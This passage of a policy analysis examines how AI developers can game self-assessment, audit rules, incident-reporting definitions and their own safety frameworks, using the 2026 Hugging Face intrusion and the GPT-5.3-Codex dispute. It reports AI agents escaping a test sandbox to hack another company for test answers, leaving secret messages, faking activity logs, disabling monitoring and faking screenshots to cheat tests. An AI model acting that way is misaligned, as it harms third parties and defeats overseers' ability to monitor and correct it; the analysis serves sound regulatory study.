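One way is to choose among benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to measure a model's abilities. Imagine a rule that requires stronger safeguards if a model scores 45% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. The model's true ability is 50%. On a single test of 100 questions, it would score below 45% by luck about 14% of the time. If the developer runs five such tests with different questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance of getting at least one result below 45% is

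1 − (1 − 0.136)^5 ≈ 52%.

Under a self-assessment clause, a developer could run many tests and report only the favorable results. Every number it reported would be true. A rule can prevent this by requiring the developer to name its tests in advance and publish all the results.

Meta provided a documented example of selection in April 2025, although in marketing rather than under a legal duty. It advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high position on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, but the version that earned the position was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. A developer facing a safety threshold would want a low score instead, and could get one the same way, by choosing which version to test.

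Another way is weak *elicitation*. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it good instructions, software tools and several attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a dangerous task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 5%. A criminal who makes 50 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer has about a 92% chance of success (1 − 0.95^50).

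Developers can also underestimate a model by testing a version that refuses dangerous requests. The test then measures how well the refusals work, not what the model could do for someone who got around them. Deliberately weak elicitation is hard to punish because it looks like a lack of time or skill. The EU's Code of Practice addresses weak elicitation by asking for elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what realistic attackers could do. Deciding whether a developer has met this standard takes technical judgment, so a regulator needs its own experts.

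A firm can also buy an audit mainly for show. The best evidence again comes from Local Law 144. Its audits compare groups by an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American employers try to stay above 0.8 because a lower ratio can lead to a discrimination claim under federal law.

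Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the Cornell students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't post it. *Null Compliance* points to an obvious motive: a federal lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines, which could reach $547,500 a year for one continuous violation.

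An employer that hides a required audit clearly breaks the law. However, the auditors' accounts are anonymous, and the pattern has other possible explanations, such as measurement errors. At least one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) counted 25 companies that had posted audits by September 2024, two of which had since removed them.

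Other choices are lawful but still make an audit less informative. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers used this option for 20% of the ratios, most often for indigenous groups. Such small numbers would have made those ratios unreliable, but omitting them means the audits provide the least information about some of the groups that employers hire least often. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose this. The rules let auditors decide what evidence and what access to the software they need.

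Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the reports they could find by November 2024, 44 in total, covering 116 bias audits. They found missing demographic data and doubtful use of "test data" instead of real applicants' records. In the Cornell study, several employers had posted the same report as their software vendor. Such a shared report can't show how the tool performs on each employer's own applicants.

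### What each remedy costs and where it fails

Lawmakers have four main ways to check a firm's assessment of itself.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | The firm, which pays fees and gives the auditor staff time and access | The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Duty to file reasons | The firm, but only a little | Officials may never read them |
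| Random inspection | The regulator, which needs expert staff, and the few firms it selects | With few inspections, most firms will never face one |
| Liability for false statements | Almost nobody until there is a case, then both sides | A prosecutor can rarely prove that a judgement was false |

An audit is the most thorough of these, but it doesn't help when a firm says the duty to have an audit doesn't apply to it, which was the basic problem in New York City. A duty to file reasons is a better start for decisions about whether a law applies. If every employer with a scoring tool had to send the city one page explaining why the law did or didn't cover it, the city would know how many tools there were, and researchers could calculate a compliance rate.

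Filing reasons also makes liability more useful, because an employer that stays silent has made no false statement to be held liable for. If it writes that the score counts for 35% of each decision, an inspector can compare that claim with its records. Article 6(4) of the AI Act already combines a written assessment with the possibility of a fine, so the main addition would be regular inspections of a random sample. Random selection matters because an authority that waits for complaints will mostly learn about visible harm.

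Independent audits are better suited to checking whether a firm has met a duty that it accepts. Their main weakness is that the firm often chooses and pays its auditor, but this has a well-tested partial remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by industrial plants often reported false pollution readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, officials assigned them to plants at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

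The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate. Few people can audit a frontier model, which makes random assignment harder and conflicts of interest more likely. Lawmakers could still have someone other than the audited firm select and pay the auditor, as the experiment did.

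Illinois has not gone that far. The developer itself must hire the outside auditor for the yearly check, which Latham & Watkins (2026) call a compliance audit. An auditor may therefore confirm that a developer followed its safety framework even if the framework required very little.

### California's laws on AI auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but hasn't required frontier developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

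SB 813 creates a category of state-designated assessors called independent verification organisations. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these assessors, covering their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. A company may pay its assessor market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. However, the company still chooses the assessor, so an assessor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

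The law also limits what a company gains from an assessment. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, which would have made a leniently granted certificate very valuable. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. Companies therefore gain less from an audit bought for show, but careful developers also have less reason to pay for a serious one.

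From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public register, and the agency can investigate auditors for misconduct and remove them. Auditors must not conduct an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

The official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that earlier versions were stricter in one respect. They would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final version bars the auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit". An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the company days later, provided nobody had discussed one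 beforehand. The general ban on conflicts of interest might still apply, but the agency would have to argue that from the facts of the case, whereas under the 12-month rule it would only have had to check the dates.

A reviewer should also test the limits of the register, which applies to audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". On one possible reading, a developer could hire an unregistered firm for a voluntary "safety review" that looks much like an audit to the public. The agency could prevent confusion by requiring such reviews to state that they aren't registered audits.

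The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills because they would create a separate auditing regime in California while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that the laws build the infrastructure for future audit requirements. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues likewise argue that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The first compulsory audits may come before that system is ready, because Illinois requires them from January 2028, a year before California's register has to open.

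## Testing the definition of a reportable incident

Incident reporting also depends on the developer's judgement, because the developer is usually the first to decide whether an accident is serious enough to report. A reviewer can test the definition of a reportable incident by checking whether it covers real accidents. The most useful accident for this test so far happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

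### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Without being told to, the models left their isolated test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The attack involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, but there were no reports of injuries.

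Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Of the three state reporting laws, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four categories:

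- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control" of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

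The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most powerful model, the developer wouldn't have to tell the state until someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that such a law mostly produces reports of disasters that the government would hear about anyway.

SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 24-hour duty covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to cut off a hospital's power, the duty doesn't apply until someone is injured, unless the event fits the fourth category.

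### Applying the fourth category

Only the fourth category could cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and it has three conditions.

*Deception against the developer.* In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The models had tried to cheat on OpenAI's test, but they may have just been using every available means to solve it, and there was no public evidence that they had hidden their efforts. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This makes the case for deception much stronger.

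The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion applies only to tests designed to bring out deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider the condition arguably met. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

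The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since researchers who deliberately tempt a model to deceive them shouldn't have to report every time it does. However, the developer decides how to describe its test, so it could say it is studying "unexpected behaviour" and try to exclude almost anything the model does. A dated test plan, written before the test, would make this harder.

*Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest condition to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from the mass harm the law is meant to address. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, and a risk can increase before anyone gets hurt.

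The law also doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If OpenAI already believed that its model was exceptionally good at hacking, it could argue that the intrusion only confirmed a known risk. On that reading, a developer that considers its model very dangerous would have less to report than one that considers it harmless.

The state concluded that the duty did not apply. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings about the faked logs. In September, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but a developer's own models escaping and attacking another company is hardly an ordinary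 cybersecurity incident. No court has interpreted the definition yet.

### How "and" narrows a definition

Each condition in the fourth category may look reasonable alone, but an incident must meet all three. Imagine 100 incidents in which a model gets around its developer's controls. Suppose that 60% involve provable deception, 70% happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and 20% demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. If the conditions are independent, the number of reportable incidents is

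100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 8.

If the law kept the exclusion for tests but required *either* deception *or* increased risk, the number would be

100 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 48.

In practice, the conditions probably overlap, because a model that deceives its developer is also more likely to be dangerous. But even with complete overlap, the first version could cover at most 20 incidents, because only 20 meet its strictest condition.

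Uncertainty about each condition also compounds. If a definition has three independent conditions, and a developer's lawyers think that an incident has a 70% chance of meeting each one, the chance that it meets all three is only 34%. The lawyers could therefore think that the incident probably meets each condition and still conclude that the company probably doesn't have to report it.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Under the bill's definition, an incident had to fit only one of several types, including a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls. But it also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have objected much as it could under SB 53's third condition.

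### The legal response

Fifteen state attorneys general, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and suggested that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They also demanded that OpenAI stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it can do so safely. A pause would prevent another escape from such a test, but OpenAI would also know less about what its models can do.

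California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair business practices laws, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

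On 21 August, OpenAI had asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls *and* compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This definition would cover near misses, because the conduct only has to be capable of causing harm. But it would exclude an agent that takes over a website without being able to reach confidential data, because both conditions must be met. It would also exclude anything that happens entirely inside OpenAI, because no third party is involved.

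By early December, California had not changed the definition. The two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September don't affect it. Later that month, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations include wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

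On 7 December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would toughen SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the bill, lists two sections on critical safety incidents. According to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White), the legislature will start serious work on such bills in January 2027.

### A drafting gap without avoidance

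The intrusion revealed a gap in the drafting of SB 53. The law is supposed to ensure that the state learns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but the state interpreted it as not requiring a report when such models escaped and attacked another company.

There is no evidence that OpenAI designed its test to avoid the reporting duty, and having an accident that the duty doesn't cover is not in itself avoidance. OpenAI also announced its models' role although SB 53 didn't require it to. The announcement is only modest evidence of openness, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public and reported it to the FBI.

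Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. If SB 53 didn't cover these incidents, the gap in the law allowed OpenAI to keep quiet about them, but if it covered some of them, failing to report those would be a breach. The public figures don't show which is true, because reports to the state are confidential. To prove deliberate avoidance, an investigator would need something like an internal message proposing to call ordinary work an "evaluation" to avoid reporting an incident.

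Voluntary disclosure is still a poor substitute for a duty to disclose, because the company decides what outsiders can examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

### Testing the proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena would make any theft of a model, loss of control or deception reportable, even if nobody is harmed. This would cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The table applies three definitions to five incidents, some real and some imaginary.

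| Incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face intrusion | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Agents take over an outside website but can't reach confidential data | No, unless they also meet all three conditions of the fourth category | No | Yes |
| Agents secretly switch off their developer's monitoring | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
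| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |
| A model fakes a screenshot to pass a test | Almost certainly not | No | Yes, if read literally |

The fake screenshot is a real example from METR, which found that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If every deception were reportable, developers might have to send the state thousands of trivial reports, and officials could miss the important ones. Drafters could limit this trigger to deception that gives a model access its developer had denied it, or that weakens the developer's monitoring. The developer can check this added condition in its records, but it can't do the same for "materially increased catastrophic risk".

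With that limit, the number of reports should be manageable. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. An SB 53 report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was being used internally. Arnold and Llerena suggest a wide definition for brief reports like these and a narrower one for more demanding disclosures.

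Giving the reasons can be difficult, though, because a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it until after an investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should produce this information, so developers shouldn't need it before they report. They suggest that the developer file a simple notice first and a fuller report once it has dealt with the incident. SB 53 allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its report if it learns more after filing.

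SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report later. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until after Hugging Face had stopped it. The deadline could instead run from the day a developer with reasonable monitoring would have discovered the incident.

*Periodic reports* could cover the less urgent incidents. Another of the December bills, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require monthly reports on developers' models and use of computing resources, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Such reports let a developer group similar incidents and make it harder to stay silent about a bad month. But they would arrive too late to help a victim like Hugging Face, so they can only supplement rapid notices.

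Arnold and Llerena also want a narrow *rulemaking power*, so that an agency can add new types of incident and remove those that have become familiar. Without one, Californians must wait for a new law, and almost five months passed between the intrusion and the introduction of AB 1. To reduce the risk of an official targeting one company, the legislature could require public consultation, make each change apply to all developers, and let the agency change only which incidents are reportable, not who must report them.

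Developers also worry that an incident report may reveal trade secrets or a security weakness that others could exploit. California already exempts the reports from its public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The greater danger may be that too few people learn from the reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, which won't help a company that needs to fix a vulnerability now. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting governments warn vulnerable companies directly.

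The *incumbents' advantage* objection is that large developers can afford to comply with new rules that would hold back their smaller rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that OpenAI's proposals could create a regulatory "moat", though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs.

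This objection is much stronger against compulsory monitoring than against reporting. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research, whereas a short incident report might take an afternoon. Lawmakers could require every frontier developer to report the incidents it knows about, and require only the larger ones to monitor continuously. Under this compromise, a small developer might never notice a reportable incident.

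### Why a reporting duty can discourage risk assessments

Some reporting duties depend on an assessment instead of an accident. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to provide summaries of their assessments of internal use. If a law doesn't set a minimum standard for those assessments, a developer can reduce what it has to disclose by assessing less.

Suppose a developer thinks that a thorough assessment has a 20% chance of revealing a serious danger, and that reporting the danger would cost it $20 million in delays and legal fees. The reporting duty then adds $4 million to the expected cost of the assessment. The developer can avoid that cost by doing a superficial assessment that finds nothing. Any danger would remain, but the developer wouldn't have to lie to the state, because it wouldn't know about the danger.

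The lawsuit against OpenAI may strengthen this incentive. In his complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor that had never looked for such problems would have given him less to cite.

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments, so that a developer can't reduce its duties by looking less carefully. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Lawmakers could go further and bar the state from using a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that filed it. The protection should cover only the report itself, because otherwise a negligent developer could escape liability for an accident just by reporting it.

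## Testing company safety frameworks

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow a safety framework that it wrote, is the first to interpret, and can amend. If a promise becomes inconvenient, the developer can read it leniently or rewrite it, so it has less need to find clever ways around the rules than a firm facing an ordinary law. A reviewer should examine who controls each decision as closely as the framework's thresholds.

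### How to read a framework

A good first step is to underline every "will", "may" and "can", along with the words that qualify them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is useful for practice because two public disputes have depended on its wording. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing dangers, and one at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger.

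Some of OpenAI's promises are weaker than they look at first.

| What OpenAI promises | What qualifies the promise |
|---|---|
| Not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI decides what is sufficient |
| To have outsiders evaluate a model's dangerous abilities | Only if OpenAI thinks the model warrants it, and "when available and feasible" |
| To publish test results for major releases | OpenAI may redact or summarise them, for example to protect intellectual property |
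| To let its safety group consult independent experts | The group "may opt" to do so |

The framework also sets a higher threshold for harm than SB 53 does. It addresses "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Catastrophic risk under SB 53 starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 500 people might therefore fall under the law's definition but not the framework's.

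The reviewer should then find out who decides that a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a "holistic judgment", so a high score alone doesn't determine whether the model has reached the threshold. The chief executive, or someone they designate, can approve or reject the group's recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company has to agree to them.

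Testers should also trace what follows from the decision. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Read alone, this passage would let work resume as soon as OpenAI had written the safeguards down. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the better reading is that they must also exist and work. But a company in a hurry could rely on the first passage.

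The last thing to check is who may change the text. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so the framework's strictest rule might change before it ever applied.

### A formal version of this reading

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied "affordance analysis" to the same text. An affordance is something an object makes possible for a particular person. A football, for example, affords a game only to people who can play and have others to play with. The method rates a text's effect on an action using a scale of six terms: refuse, discourage, allow, encourage, request and demand.

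Coggins and colleagues applied this scale to the three main decision-makers: the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. They concluded that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three, only allows evaluation in the other 18, and demands it in none.

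The most useful finding is that the chief executive can act without the Safety Advisory Group. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A reader who looked only at the capability thresholds would miss this, because they don't cover who can overrule the people testing the model.

Other findings are less convincing. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't demand anything partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same reasoning would imply that a statute can't demand anything either. They also wrote before SB 53 took effect, and a framework that the law makes binding has legal force. Because version 2 dropped the labels "low" and "medium", they conclude that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities, but "allows" would be more accurate.

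The small number of categories is also a less serious flaw than it sounds, because OpenAI designed the framework for the most severe harms. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the company tests for bias, false statements and other problems separately. Their objection that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee is out of date. They cite an announcement from May 2024, but Altman left the committee that September.

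### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. An argument followed about a table in the company's Preparedness Framework.

For each threshold, the table describes the risk in one column and the required safeguards in the next. At the High cyber level, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. The safeguards column sets no condition on how independently the model can work.

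The risk column does mention independence. It warns that the ability to bypass OpenAI's controls, "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, could undermine the company's ability to manage all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI announced in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High level. In a later section, it conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", because the monitoring reviewed the model's activity but could not stop it in time. OpenAI explained in a note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability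 occurs together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove its new model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

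OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

OpenAI's reading has some support. A model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to escape or sabotage research, and the risk column gives the combination of hacking ability and long-range autonomy as the reason for concern. Another table in the framework lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy if a model also reaches the High level in any area. This could mean that OpenAI needs the report only when both conditions are met.

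The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though. The safeguards column contains other conditions, such as "before external deployment", so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm. OpenAI would hardly need to list this argument if limited autonomy removed the safeguards requirement altogether, so limited autonomy is a way to *meet* the requirement, with evidence in a safeguards report.

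OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two halves of its argument. It labeled GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity without definitive proof, because it couldn't rule that out. But it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, also without definitive proof, while admitting that it had no robust tests for this ability. The system card reported signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in hacking tests, and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, its own reading of the framework might have required the safeguards.

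In April 2025, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy from the abilities it tracks most closely to a list for further research, because it thought it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that autonomy was "emerging rapidly" and needed tracking at the top level. Ten months later, OpenAI's defence depended on this ability, which it still couldn't measure well.

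In February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation is publicly known. The Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. If OpenAI's reading of its framework is wrong, it breached the framework rather than using a loophole; if the reading is right, the framework had a gap. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with choosing a convenient interpretation, which is grade 3 on the five-step evidence scale, but no public evidence shows that it knew of the stricter reading and set out to avoid it.

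### "Of all severity levels"

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 weakened the argument about autonomy, because the models had worked independently for days. It also started a dispute about whether they had reached the next level, Critical, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts thought they had.

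The framework gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's models had used at least one "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, to reach the internet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put them at the Critical level. But he accepted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left OpenAI room to disagree, because it could mean that to reach that level, models must also find the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

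On the strictest reading, a model that found a hundred moderate flaws and no severe ones would stay below the threshold. That makes some sense, since severe flaws do the most damage, but OpenAI could also have meant that flaws of any severity count. "Many" raises a similar problem, because a few successful attacks might not meet the threshold, however serious.

The second route avoids both phrases, so the models' defenders would have to argue that the strategy wasn't novel or the target wasn't hardened. Hugging Face is a large technology company, but that doesn't establish how well it had protected the targeted systems. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the Critical level and said it was conducting a review.

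OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the intrusion. The other was a more capable, unreleased model that the statement didn't name. But OpenAI did say it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a different model that had played no part in the intrusion.

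OpenAI's later treatment of Astra gives some idea of how it reads the definition. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as Critical after the model had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The published evidence doesn't cover a long list of critical systems, so OpenAI apparently didn't take "many" very literally. However, control of an operating system is the kind of severe result that Johnston had suggested might be missing in July, so the Astra decision doesn't prove that OpenAI should have classified the earlier models as Critical.

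The Astra case also shows that the timing of a finding can affect a duty to halt. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same statement, that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The framework requires a halt only until adequate safeguards are specified, so a developer that delays the finding until its safeguards are ready may never have to halt.

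OpenAI did slow down before the formal finding. It estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The sequence is at most grade 3, because it could also reflect the ordinary time needed to test a new model. A framework could avoid the problem by starting the halt when the developer can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold, which in this case was 7 August.

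### Revisions shortly before a release

A reviewer can check whether a revision helped a company release its next model by applying the old text to that model. If the company could have released the model under either version, the timing of the revision matters little. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks in version 2 of its framework, which it published one day before releasing o3. But the earlier version allowed the release of models with medium persuasive ability, so the change would have mattered only if o3 had scored above medium.

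Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, raises more suspicion. The policy requires stronger sets of protections for more capable models. On 14 May, Anthropic changed the third set so that its security measures no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that set.

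Anthropic assigned protection against such insiders to a higher level of security, along with protection against the most capable state attackers. That distinction is reasonable, and preparing to use a standard for the first time can reveal that it is unclear. But Anthropic narrowed a requirement just before it had to meet it. Without evidence that the company would otherwise have failed, this case is grade 3.

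Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's core promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which is a party to several of these disputes, but Anthropic's own people gave the reasons for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements because of it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

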